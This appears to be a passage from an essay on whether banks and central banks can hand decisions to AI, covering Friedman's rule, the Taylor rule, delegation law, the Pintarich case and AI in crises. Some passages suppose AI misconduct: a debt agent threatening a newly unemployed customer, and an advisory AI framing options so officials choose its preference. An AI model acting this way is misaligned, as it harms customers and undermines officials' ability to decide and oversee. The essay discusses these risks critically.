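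Banks let employees fill gaps in their instructions. A branch manager with a vague instruction uses her judgement, and her position means she can be asked to justify it. An AI agent holds no such position, so a bank has reason to give it narrower instructions than it would give an equally capable person, and to send cases that the instructions do not settle to an employee.

A committee can test how much of the debt agent's behavior it has actually decided. Before approving the agent, its members could read 30 real cases, write down what they would want to happen in each, and then compare their answers with what the agent did. If the agent threatened legal action against a customer who had just lost her job, and no member had thought about such customers, the committee could add unemployment to the triggers for human approval. It could repeat the test with new cases whenever the agent's model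 or instructions change.

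## Central banks and supervisors

A customer who dislikes how one bank lends can try another, but has no such choice with a central bank. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, everyone in the country with a variable-rate loan pays more. Supervisors can close a bank over its owners' objections. Because supervisors also give orders, unlike a lender refusing a loan, they need the kind of justification that philosophers usually ask of governments.

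Central banks and supervisors get their authority from a legislature that gave a specific power to a named body. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) is responsible for setting interest rates. Its 12 voting members are seven governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Congress did not give the FOMC the freedom to reassign its authority that shareholders give a private bank's board over lending. If the committee adopted whatever rate a model produced, Americans could still blame its 12 members, but those members would no longer be making the decision that Congress gave them.

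Legislatures grant central banks independence for purposes they choose, such as keeping politicians from cutting rates before an election, and can take it back. This weakens the argument that a machine should set rates because it would be even more independent. Cyr separates functional authority, which people accept for its results, from existential authority, where it matters who decides. Setting interest rates involves both, since it requires a technical estimate of how much a quarter-point rise will reduce inflation and a nontechnical judgment about how much unemployment to risk for that reduction.

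### Friedman's computer

Economists argued over whether a formula should replace the central bank's committee long before AI could have done the job. Milton Friedman wanted the Federal Reserve to increase the money supply by a steady 3% a year. He told members of Congress that a central bank with that task would be a modest accounting agency and that "you might as well replace it with a computer". Friedman (1984), in *Monetary Policy Structures*, attributed the Federal Reserve's resistance to self-interest, arguing that nobody would rank the head of such an agency among the most important people in the country.

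Friedman preferred a computer to the committee because he wanted to remove the committee's discretion, not because he thought the computer would be wiser. He thought it unacceptable in a democracy that unelected people could cause a major inflation or recession. By 1984 his ideal was to abolish the Federal Reserve and freeze the stock of money that the central bank itself creates, preferably by constitutional amendment. His argument gives little support to letting a modern AI system set interest rates, because such a system would also be unelected and would have at least as much discretion as the committee.

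Friedman also described how an institution can escape a published target. In 1975 Congress told the Federal Reserve to announce its targets for money growth a year ahead. According to Friedman, the Federal Reserve then switched between several definitions of money and let the starting point drift. Suppose the target is 3% growth from 100, but the quantity of money reaches 108 instead of 103. To get back on course, the central bank should aim for about 106 the following year. If it instead aims for 3% growth from 108, or about 111, it never has to make up for the overshoot.

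A fixed rule has its own weakness, which Friedman's figures illustrate. He estimated that new interest-paying bank accounts had reduced velocity, the rate at which people spend the money they hold, by about 11%. If that happened within a year under his 3% rule, total spending would change by:

1.03 × 0.89 = 0.917

An 8% fall in spending would mean a deep recession, and a computer following the rule would do nothing about it.

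### The Taylor rule

The economist John Taylor proposed a formula that responds to the economy. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, wrote it as:

*r* = *p* + 0.5*y* + 0.5(*p* − 2) + 2

Here *r* is the interest rate the central bank should set, *p* is inflation over the past year, and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its trend. The first 2 is the inflation target. The last 2 is the neutral real rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down. With 3% inflation and output 1% below trend, the rule gives:

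3 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 2 = 5%

Inflation appears twice in the formula, so a one-percentage-point rise in inflation raises the interest rate by one and a half points. Borrowing then becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation, which brings inflation down.

Taylor's formula closely matched what the Federal Reserve did between 1987 and 1992. The main exception was after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Federal Reserve cut rates to keep money flowing. Taylor thought the cut was right, and he did not want officials to follow the formula mechanically. They have to judge, for example, whether a rise in prices is temporary and what the economy's trend is. He wrote that operating a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer".

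A current AI model could examine all the price measures Taylor listed, so that sentence is out of date. His reason for having a rule holds up better. Under pure discretion, officials start afresh at every meeting, and the public has to guess what they will do next. If people trust a central bank to follow a plan, they set wages and prices accordingly, and the bank can control inflation with less unemployment.

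### A formula that informs openly

The Federal Reserve publishes the results of several such formulas and explains why it does not simply obey them. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which it sent to Congress in July, compares four rules. They use the unemployment rate in place of the output gap, and they disagree even when they receive the same data. Suppose inflation is 3%, the neutral real rate is 2%, the current interest rate is 4%, and unemployment has risen over the past year to half a point above its long-run level:

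| Rule | Calculation | Prescribed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (1993) | 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 5% |
| Balanced approach, which gives unemployment twice the weight | 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 1 | 4.5% |
| First difference, which starts from the current rate | 4 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 4% |

The fourth rule is Taylor's rule, corrected for periods when rates were already near zero and could not fall further. Nobody can observe the neutral rate directly either. If it is really 1%, Taylor's rule gives 4% instead of 5%. Anyone who handed the decision to a formula would first have to choose the formula and its inputs, just as someone has to choose a lender's 8% cut-off.

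In the first quarter of 2026, the four rules prescribed rates a little above the 3.5% to 3.75% range the FOMC had held since the start of the year. The Federal Reserve gives general reasons for departing from the rules. They use only a few variables and depend on uncertain estimates, and during the pandemic the original Taylor rule prescribed rates far below zero. The prescriptions also don't account for how differently the economy would have developed if the committee had followed the rules all along.

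Outsiders can recalculate what the policy rules prescribe, see how far the committee departed from them and ask it why. An applicant for a €20,000 loan rarely has anything comparable. In *Using rules for benchmarking*, Arias and Drautzburg (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, run several rules through a model of the economy and argue that doing so regularly would improve communication and make policy more systematic.

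The published reasons are fairly general, however, and a bill in Congress would have required more specific ones. The House Financial Services Committee's *Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015* (2015) would have written Taylor's formula into law as a "Reference Policy Rule". Within 48 hours of each meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee, the Fed chair would have had to send Congress that committee's own rule, say how far it departed from Taylor's and justify the difference in detail. Congress's auditors would have checked whether the Fed complied. The Fed could still have abandoned its rule when market conditions changed, provided it explained why and submitted a new one.

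Supporters of H.R. 3189 argued in the Congressional Record (2015) that accountability and independence are compatible. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that the bill would expose interest-rate decisions to short-term political pressure. The House passed it in November 2015, but it died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB3189* (2015).

The bill left the decision with the FOMC, so it was closer to a duty to give reasons than to setting policy by formula. Yellen's worry was still reasonable, because officials who must justify every departure from the rule within two days may stop departing from it. The imaginary bank's loan officers faced the same pressure when they had to write reasons only for overrides. Requiring the committee to justify following the rule as well would have reduced that pressure.

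Benchmarks can also be used to threaten a central banker's job. A later bill, published by Rep. Buddy Carter's office (2025), would let the president remove the Federal Reserve's chair for missing certain benchmarks. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the president could do this if the interest rate was more than two percentage points away from the average of any two benchmarks for two consecutive quarters. One benchmark is a measure of consumer prices and another is the inflation that bond investors expect. If the first shows 3% inflation and the second 2.6%, their average is 2.8%. A chair who kept the rate at the 5% that Taylor's rule prescribes would be 2.2 points away and could be removed after two quarters.

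### Passing on a public power

The FOMC can consult a formula without anyone's permission, but public law restricts what officials may hand over. Under the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. Courts treat this as a presumption about what the legislature meant, because the legislature presumably chose a particular body for its expertise or because it could hold that body to account. Many statutes allow further delegation.

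Modern government could not work if ministers had to take every decision themselves. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a British food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, not the responsible minister, had ordered it. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. It held that officials act in the minister's name, and that the minister answers to Parliament for their decisions and for choosing suitable officials to make them.

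The Carltona principle does not clearly cover software. The court assumed that a suitable official would consider the matter on the minister's behalf, so the principle may not allow decisions that no person has considered. The argument for including software is that a department with millions of cases needs help, and the minister can answer to Parliament for a program as easily as for a clerk. The principle also fits independent central banks poorly, because a minister does not answer to Parliament for each of a central bank's decisions, and the law often specifies who sits on the committee that votes.

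### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

An Australian tax case considered what happens when an official sends a letter announcing a decision that the official has not made. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. The law gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a deputy, and an officer in Hobart could act in the deputy's name. After talking to Pintarich, the officer typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter accepted a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which it said included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out.

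Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed most of the interest. The officer said he had never decided to cancel it and had believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges accepted that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter, so there was no decision.

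Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought it would upset basic principles of administrative law if officials could disown what looked like a decision by pointing to what they had been thinking. The officer had the authority, the case was his, and nothing warned Pintarich of a mistake. Kerr added that computers already made many government decisions without human thought, so the usual idea of a decision might soon be "an artefact of the past". He doubted the majority's view that such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

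Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal in the Pintarich case, according to Campbell's *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018). Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office has since endorsed the majority's test.

Kerr has the better argument about who should bear the risk. If a private bank's software had sent Pintarich the same offer, a court would generally have asked how a reasonable customer would read it, not what an employee was thinking. Under the majority's test, the citizen bears the loss from a template that the authority wrote and its officer did not check.

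The test protects the principle that a power belongs to the person who received it, because it stops a machine from exercising that power by accident, but it has awkward results. Suppose a supervisor's software approves a bank's new director without any official looking at the file. On the majority's reasoning, the supervisor could say a year later that it never approved her. If the software refused her instead, she might struggle to challenge the refusal, since courts often review only decisions.

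Legislatures can solve this by stating in law whose decision it is. Kerr mentioned Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own and so makes the agency answerable for what its software does. Such a clause suits the registration of business names, which follows simple rules, but a legislature would need far better reasons to include one in a law on closing banks.

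### Advice that officials cannot refuse

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), the economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt that a cautious authority could keep AI in an advisory role and leave every decision to officials. They say this may be "wishful thinking". Officials may be unable to follow the AI's model of the financial system, and the AI may present them with one sensible option and one disastrous one. It could even select the options so that officials choose the one it ranks highest, as human advisers sometimes do.

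Imagine an official on a Sunday evening, with markets in Asia about to open. An AI system advises the central bank to make an emergency loan and predicts that refusing will cause €500 billion of damage. The loan would cost the central bank €2 billion on average. She cannot check the analysis in time, so she asks how likely it must be to justify the loan:

€2 billion ÷ €500 billion = 0.4%

She should approve the loan even if she is 99% sure the AI is wrong. She still has the legal power to refuse, but there is almost no forecast under which she would be free to use it.

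Her decision is easier if the central bank has already estimated the AI's false alarm rate, which she cannot work out on a Sunday evening. If the AI raises 50 such alarms for every real emergency, each alarm has a 2% chance of being right, and she should still lend. If it raises 1,000, the chance is 0.1% and she should refuse. Danielsson and Uthemann want AI systems to report how accurate their recommendations are, and want authorities to consult several vendors on important questions.

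It is hard to test how AI would perform in a banking crisis. A typical OECD member has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43, and each crisis is different. AI therefore does best at routine supervision, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, and may be least reliable in a crisis, when decisions matter most. Models have improved greatly since 2023 and can reason about unfamiliar situations, which weakens this argument. They still cannot reliably predict how a future finance minister will react under pressure, which even the minister cannot know in advance.

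Crises may also become faster. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who must either stay in a market or run. A crisis happens when the system's resilience, the share of investors who would have to run to break it, is below a threshold:

θ* = (*c* ÷ *b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*q* + *μ*]

Here *c* is the cost of staying, *b* is the payoff from staying if no crisis comes, *μ* is the share of investors that are AI systems, and *q* is a human investor's chance of getting out in time. AI systems are assumed always to get out in time. If *c* is half of *b* and *q* is 60%, the threshold is 0.3 when all investors are human and 0.4 when half are AI, so a system that would break if 35% of investors ran is safe in the first market and collapses in the second. No real AI-driven crisis has tested this result, which depends on the plausible assumption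 that AI systems get out faster than humans.

If a run takes minutes, officials may have no time to read advice. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann 2025) therefore proposes emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators cross set levels, with rules on collateral to protect the central bank. It adds that AI systems might pull out of a market sooner if they expect the central bank to respond slowly, so keeping a human in the loop could make a crisis more likely. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson 2025) points out that switching off a faulty AI could do more damage than the fault, because markets may by then depend on it.

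Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks lend automatically at a fixed threshold, and expect that they will probably also need AI that chooses its own intervention. The two arrangements raise very different questions of authority. With automatic lending, the central bank's committee sets the rule in advance, including the trigger, the amount and the collateral, and the legislature can authorise the scheme. Traders may learn to exploit a known trigger, but the committee can cap the lending. AI that chooses its own intervention would make the largest decisions without any committee having decided what it should do, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves doubt its reliability in a crisis.

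### How authorities use AI themselves

Central banks say much more about AI in the firms they supervise than about AI in their own decisions. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), relying on anecdotes, described the authorities' use of AI as mostly routine forecasting, basic text analysis and simple data processing. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, warned that supervisors have fewer resources than private firms and that the gap in AI use is likely to widen.

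Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in a September 2025 lecture that the bank did not use AI to formulate or set monetary policy, and wanted it to make researchers and analysts more productive. Under this strict approach, AI only informs decisions. Whether that holds in practice depends on how analysts use it. The Federal Reserve, for example, gives its policymakers a summary of reports from business contacts around the country. If a central bank let a language model write such a summary and the model left out small firms' complaints, it would influence the vote on interest rates without setting them.

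Supervisors at the European Central Bank use a tool called Heimdall to read the questionnaires that banks submit about prospective directors and flag points for staff to examine. Staff should also read some of the questionnaires in which it flags nothing, just as people should check some of the payments that an AI monitor does not flag.

The risks grow if such a tool begins to make decisions. When a human supervisor misjudges a bank, the bank can appeal, and the authority can compare her decision with its guidelines. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an AI system may not separate its guidelines from its individual decisions. An authority might also use a single system for every bank, so one error would affect them all. Running several systems would help to expose the error, but when two of them disagree about whether a bank is safe, an official has to be able to judge which is right.
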